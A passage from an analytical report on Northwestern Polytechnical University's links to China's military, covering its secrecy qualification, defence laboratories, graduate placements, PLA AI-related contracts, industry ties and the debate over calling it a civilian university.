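Even direct appropriations with civilian names can support defence work. Beihang's 2026 budget includes ¥116.39 million from a fund for basic research at centrally run universities. Beihang's aims for the money include "independent innovation in defence science and technology" (国防科技自主创新), new industrialisation and support for young researchers. It does not say how much goes to each.

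NPU's budget rules require it to publish its annual budget and final accounts once the authorities have approved them. Under the rules, the public budget follows the finance ministry's standard format, while a separate internal budget gives more detail about income and spending. A published NPU budget in the same format as those of its sister universities would show the university's size and its total for science and technology, but probably not its defence share.

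When a funder requires disclosure without specifying what to disclose, NPU's rules require it to share information about how projects spend their money, but only inside the university. The rules also require NPU to announce new projects, but only unclassified ones.

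## Secrecy qualifications and working ties to the PLA and the defence industry

A Chinese university needs a secrecy qualification (武器装备科研生产单位保密资格) to take part in classified weapons work. The state grants it to the institution as a whole. NPU held the highest class by 2019, which made it eligible for top-secret projects, but the qualification does not show which projects NPU has worked on. NPU's laboratories, graduates, contracts and industrial partners give a better idea of what it does for the PLA and the arms industry.

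### What the secrecy qualification permits

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, SASTIND and the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department oversee the qualification, and their local equivalents can also do so. In 2019 Joske described three classes, roughly equivalent to top secret, secret and confidential clearances, though China may have changed the number since then. The class determines how sensitive a holder's projects can be. A university with the qualification has to meet standards for protecting classified research and managing the people who do it.

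Many PLA procurement notices also require bidders to have a secrecy qualification. Military units do not appear to need one themselves, but use it to vet the organisations they work with. NPU's qualification is therefore consistent with its position outside the PLA.

The secrecy qualification concerns whether an organisation can keep its defence work secret. A separate production licence covers what it may develop or make. Personal security clearances are also separate and cover individuals, so NPU's approval does not entitle every professor there to see secret documents.

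By November 2017, more than 150 universities held some kind of secrecy qualification, so holding one is weak evidence of close ties to the military. A first-class qualification is much stronger evidence. Joske identified only eight universities that held one, including all of the Seven Sons, but there may have been others.

Joske does not give a date for NPU's certificate, though the Beijing Institute of Technology announced that it had passed its own examination in April 2006. Joske treats the qualification as a sign of whether a university does defence work and how sensitive that work is. This is reasonable, since a university with no interest in classified projects would have little reason to meet the standards. But the certificate covers all of NPU, including teams that study aircraft noise or airliners, so it can't show that any particular project is military.

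### Laboratories

The PLA and SASTIND jointly supervise a network of defence science and technology key laboratories (国防科技重点实验室), the military counterpart of China's civilian state key laboratories. These are China's most important military laboratories, and they receive the most funding and do the research that China considers most critical. The first dates to 1991, according to *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), a directory from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre.

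Joske reports that China had set up 74 of these laboratories by 2009, and found 39 in civilian universities. The rest were in defence conglomerates and PLA units. The 2025 directory profiles 98, up from 56 in its previous edition two years earlier. The increase reflects how many laboratories researchers were able to find, not how many China built in that time.

NPU's laboratory in this network works on drones. It received more than ¥420 million between its founding in 2001 and Joske's 2019 study, or about ¥23 million a year. This is substantial, but small compared with the almost ¥2 billion that Harbin Institute of Technology spent on defence research in 2018 alone.

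Joske also found two kinds of defence laboratory at Chinese universities that are less prestigious than the defence science and technology key laboratories: 36 defence key discipline laboratories, which first appeared around 2007, and 53 defence laboratories under the Ministry of Education. The English names of all three kinds often hide their purpose, so a foreign researcher who relied on them could easily miss the military connection. A defence science and technology key laboratory may be called simply a "national key laboratory", a defence key discipline laboratory a "fundamental science" laboratory, and a Ministry of Education defence laboratory a "B-category" laboratory.

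Some NPU staff are open about their defence work. The university describes Chang Min, vice-dean of its Institute of Unmanned Systems Technology, as deputy chief designer on several drone projects. Chang has led more than ten projects, including some in defence innovation and basic research. On the same page, the university credits a group of staff with sending many graduates to military research institutes.

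This openness may give a somewhat distorted picture of defence research. The China Aerospace Studies Institute found that university laboratories generally publish more about themselves than company laboratories do, and that military laboratories publish the least. Outsiders can therefore see more of universities' contributions to defence research than of their partners'.

### Graduates

Estimates of how many graduates go into defence vary with the employers and graduates that each source counts.

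| Source | Graduates covered | Employers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joske | Seven Sons, 2017 or 2018 | The "defence system" | Just under 30% of those with jobs; more than 10,000 a year |
| CSET | 29 leading universities, 2019 | State-owned defence companies | About 6,000, three-quarters of them from the Seven Sons |
| NPU | Its own graduates, several years to 2024 | Defence employers, not defined | More than 40% |
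| NPU | Its own undergraduates, 2024 | Defence, industry, communications and similar fields | More than 70% |

CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* examined employment data from 45 elite universities. Its results imply that state-owned defence companies hired about 4,500 people from the Seven Sons in 2019, less than half of Joske's annual figure. The two counts can still be compatible, because CSET counted only people these companies hired directly, while the "defence system" can also include other employers, such as military research institutes.

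NPU's own figure of more than 40% is higher than Joske's average for the Seven Sons. The university does not explain how it calculated this, but the figure cannot be a share of all first-degree graduates, because more than 70% of the 2024 undergraduates went on to further study, leaving fewer than 30% to take jobs. It most likely means that more than 40% of the graduates who took jobs went into defence, perhaps including those with master's degrees and doctorates. The separate employment figure of more than 70% for undergraduates is much less informative about defence, because it also includes civilian manufacturing and telecommunications.

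CSET found that defence companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees, and Joske found that as many as half of the Seven Sons' doctoral graduates went into defence. Many of the NPU undergraduates who continue their studies may therefore join the defence industry later.

NPU guides graduates towards defence employers and aims to support ten thousand students in placements at major defence institutes or universities abroad. It also turns parts of large defence research projects into topics for student innovation projects and competitions. Management students also take part. *A Thousand Students Enter National Defense* (Li, 2025) describes a July 2025 visit by 19 School of Management graduate students to the China Aero-Technology Research Institute. Two staff members led the visit, including the school's employment supervisor.

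Since 2007 a national scholarship has paid for 2,000 students a year to study subjects chosen for their value to defence, with sponsorship from the conglomerates or the nuclear weapons programme. Their contracts require them to work for their sponsor afterwards, for five years according to Joske. Joske does not say how many of the 2,000 are at NPU.

NPU says its alumni make up more than half of the chief and deputy chief designers of China's major aircraft programmes. In 2024 it brought back the chief designers of the Y-20 military transport, the Z-20 helicopter and an early-warning aircraft to teach. It also says it is the only university to have received an award for major contributions from the Party's Central Committee, the State Council and the Central Military Commission twice in a row. The award is strong evidence that the leadership values NPU's defence work. The alumni are weaker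 evidence of what NPU does now, because chief designers usually graduated decades before they reached that position.

### Contracts with the PLA

The PLA's procurement notices are the most direct public evidence of NPU's recent work for the military. A second CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024 naming the winners of AI-related contracts. The researchers used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, used language models to extract the details, and checked a sample by hand.

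NPU won 33 of the 114 contracts that went to the Seven Sons, more than any other member. NPU, Beihang and the Beijing Institute of Technology were among the PLA's 15 leading suppliers in the dataset. Harbin Engineering University won ten contracts and Nanjing University of Science and Technology nine. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 through its many institutes, the most of any research institution.

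McFaul and colleagues describe two of NPU's contracts:

- In November 2023, NPU won almost $700,000 to design and verify "a certain model algorithm".
- In January 2024, it won about $167,000 to develop an intelligent decision and control system that combines people and machines.

The second is close to the study's average for research institutions, about $161,000, and the first is more than four times as large. At that average, NPU's 33 contracts would have brought in about $5.3 million over two years. This estimate is rough because 36% of research institutions' contracts had no published value, but it suggests that NPU's contracts are better evidence of a working relationship than of a major source of income.

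McFaul and colleagues conclude that China's defence universities do applied development that directly supports the PLA, as well as basic research. The two NPU contracts support this conclusion, since both require a working product or a tested design for the PLA. Neither contract's title identifies a weapon. The study's broad definition of AI-related work also includes logistics systems, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so the 33 contracts are not necessarily all for weapons.

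The dataset leaves out classified contracts, which NPU's secrecy qualification would allow it to win, and is missing some notices from early 2023, so NPU probably did more AI work for the PLA than the study counted. The total also covers only AI, and NPU's rank among the Seven Sons could be quite different for engines or materials.

NPU stands out for how often it won PLA contracts. Winning one does not in itself make an institution part of the defence sector. Research institutions outside both the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won more than 200 of the contracts, and some of these institutions had no well-documented defence links.

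### Ties with industry

The Seven Sons and the defence industry have increasingly patented inventions together, especially since 2010. Murphy takes this finding from a 2022 study by Wang and Zhang, who call the seven universities the "principal force" in military–civil innovation. Joint patents are good evidence that researchers from both sides worked on the same inventions, but not that the inventions are weapons. China Electronics Technology Group, for example, makes power plant equipment as well as military radars. The finding also covers all seven universities together, so it does not show how many of the patents were NPU's.

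In July and August 2025, NPU posted news of visits by its School of Aeronautics to the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a conglomerate that supplies the PLA. The school went to aircraft design institutes in Shenyang and Chengdu, an aerodynamics institute in Harbin, and aircraft plants in Shenyang, Harbin and Shaanxi. Such visits can lead to research contracts and jobs, but they do not prove that either followed. According to another headline from that August, an NPU "bird", presumably a bird-like drone, had appeared in an international joint military exercise.

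The same school also has a civilian partner, the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, which builds airliners. NPU and the company run a joint research institute for large aircraft. Much of the aerodynamics and materials science behind an airliner is also useful for a military transport, so the research might eventually have military uses too.

CSET found that 13 US technology companies set up training programmes with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019, mostly to train teachers and develop courses in machine learning, big data and chip design. It warned that such companies could inadvertently help China's military modernisation.

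### Is NPU a military university?

NPU is not one of the Central Military Commission's own universities, but whether "civilian" is a good description is harder to decide.

Joske calls the Seven Sons "defence universities" because of what they do. Besides citing evidence on money, secrecy and graduates, Joske notes that hundreds of their scientists sit on PLA advisory committees and help with projects such as fighter aircraft and aircraft carriers. The universities also describe themselves as parts of the "defence system".

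Even so, Joske's database classes the Seven Sons as civilian. It rates 92 institutions "very high risk": 52 belonging to the PLA, eight security or intelligence institutions, 12 conglomerates and 20 "civilian universities". The Seven Sons have this rating, so they must be among the 20. But McFaul and colleagues exclude the Seven Sons from their definition of civilian universities. The disagreement is partly about the word "civilian", which can mean either that the military does not run a university or that the university does not specialise in military work, and NPU meets only the first definition.

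Murphy accepts that working with the Seven Sons carries a higher risk, but says foreign universities should consider the particular project, people and field before deciding. He argues that a complete ban would also stop work that has nothing to do with defence or that produces widely shared scientific advances, and could cut American universities off from talented researchers. He expects collaboration in the humanities and social sciences to carry a very different level of risk from work on sensitive technology.

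Joske does not call for a complete ban either. He accepts that much collaboration with Chinese universities benefits both sides, and recommends contracts that let a foreign university withdraw if there are signs that research is going towards military use. He and Murphy therefore differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Joske's label reasonably describes NPU as an institution, and Murphy's advice is about how to judge a project there.

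US policy relies more on the institution. All of the Seven Sons, including NPU, are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to Murphy. Exporters need a licence to send them the items it specifies. In May 2020 the Trump administration suspended visas for many Chinese postgraduates and researchers with links to organisations that support military–civil fusion. The proclamation did not name the Seven Sons, but CSET research indicated that they were likely to be among the institutions affected.

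Judging projects individually is fairer to researchers whose work has no military purpose, but it requires information that NPU may not be free to give. A foreign partner can check a laboratory's Chinese name, its staff's other projects and its published contracts, but not its classified work, and has little control over who uses the results once a joint project ends. Judging projects individually is therefore much easier to defend for a project in economics than for one in drone control, where NPU has a military laboratory and a record of winning PLA contracts in related technology.
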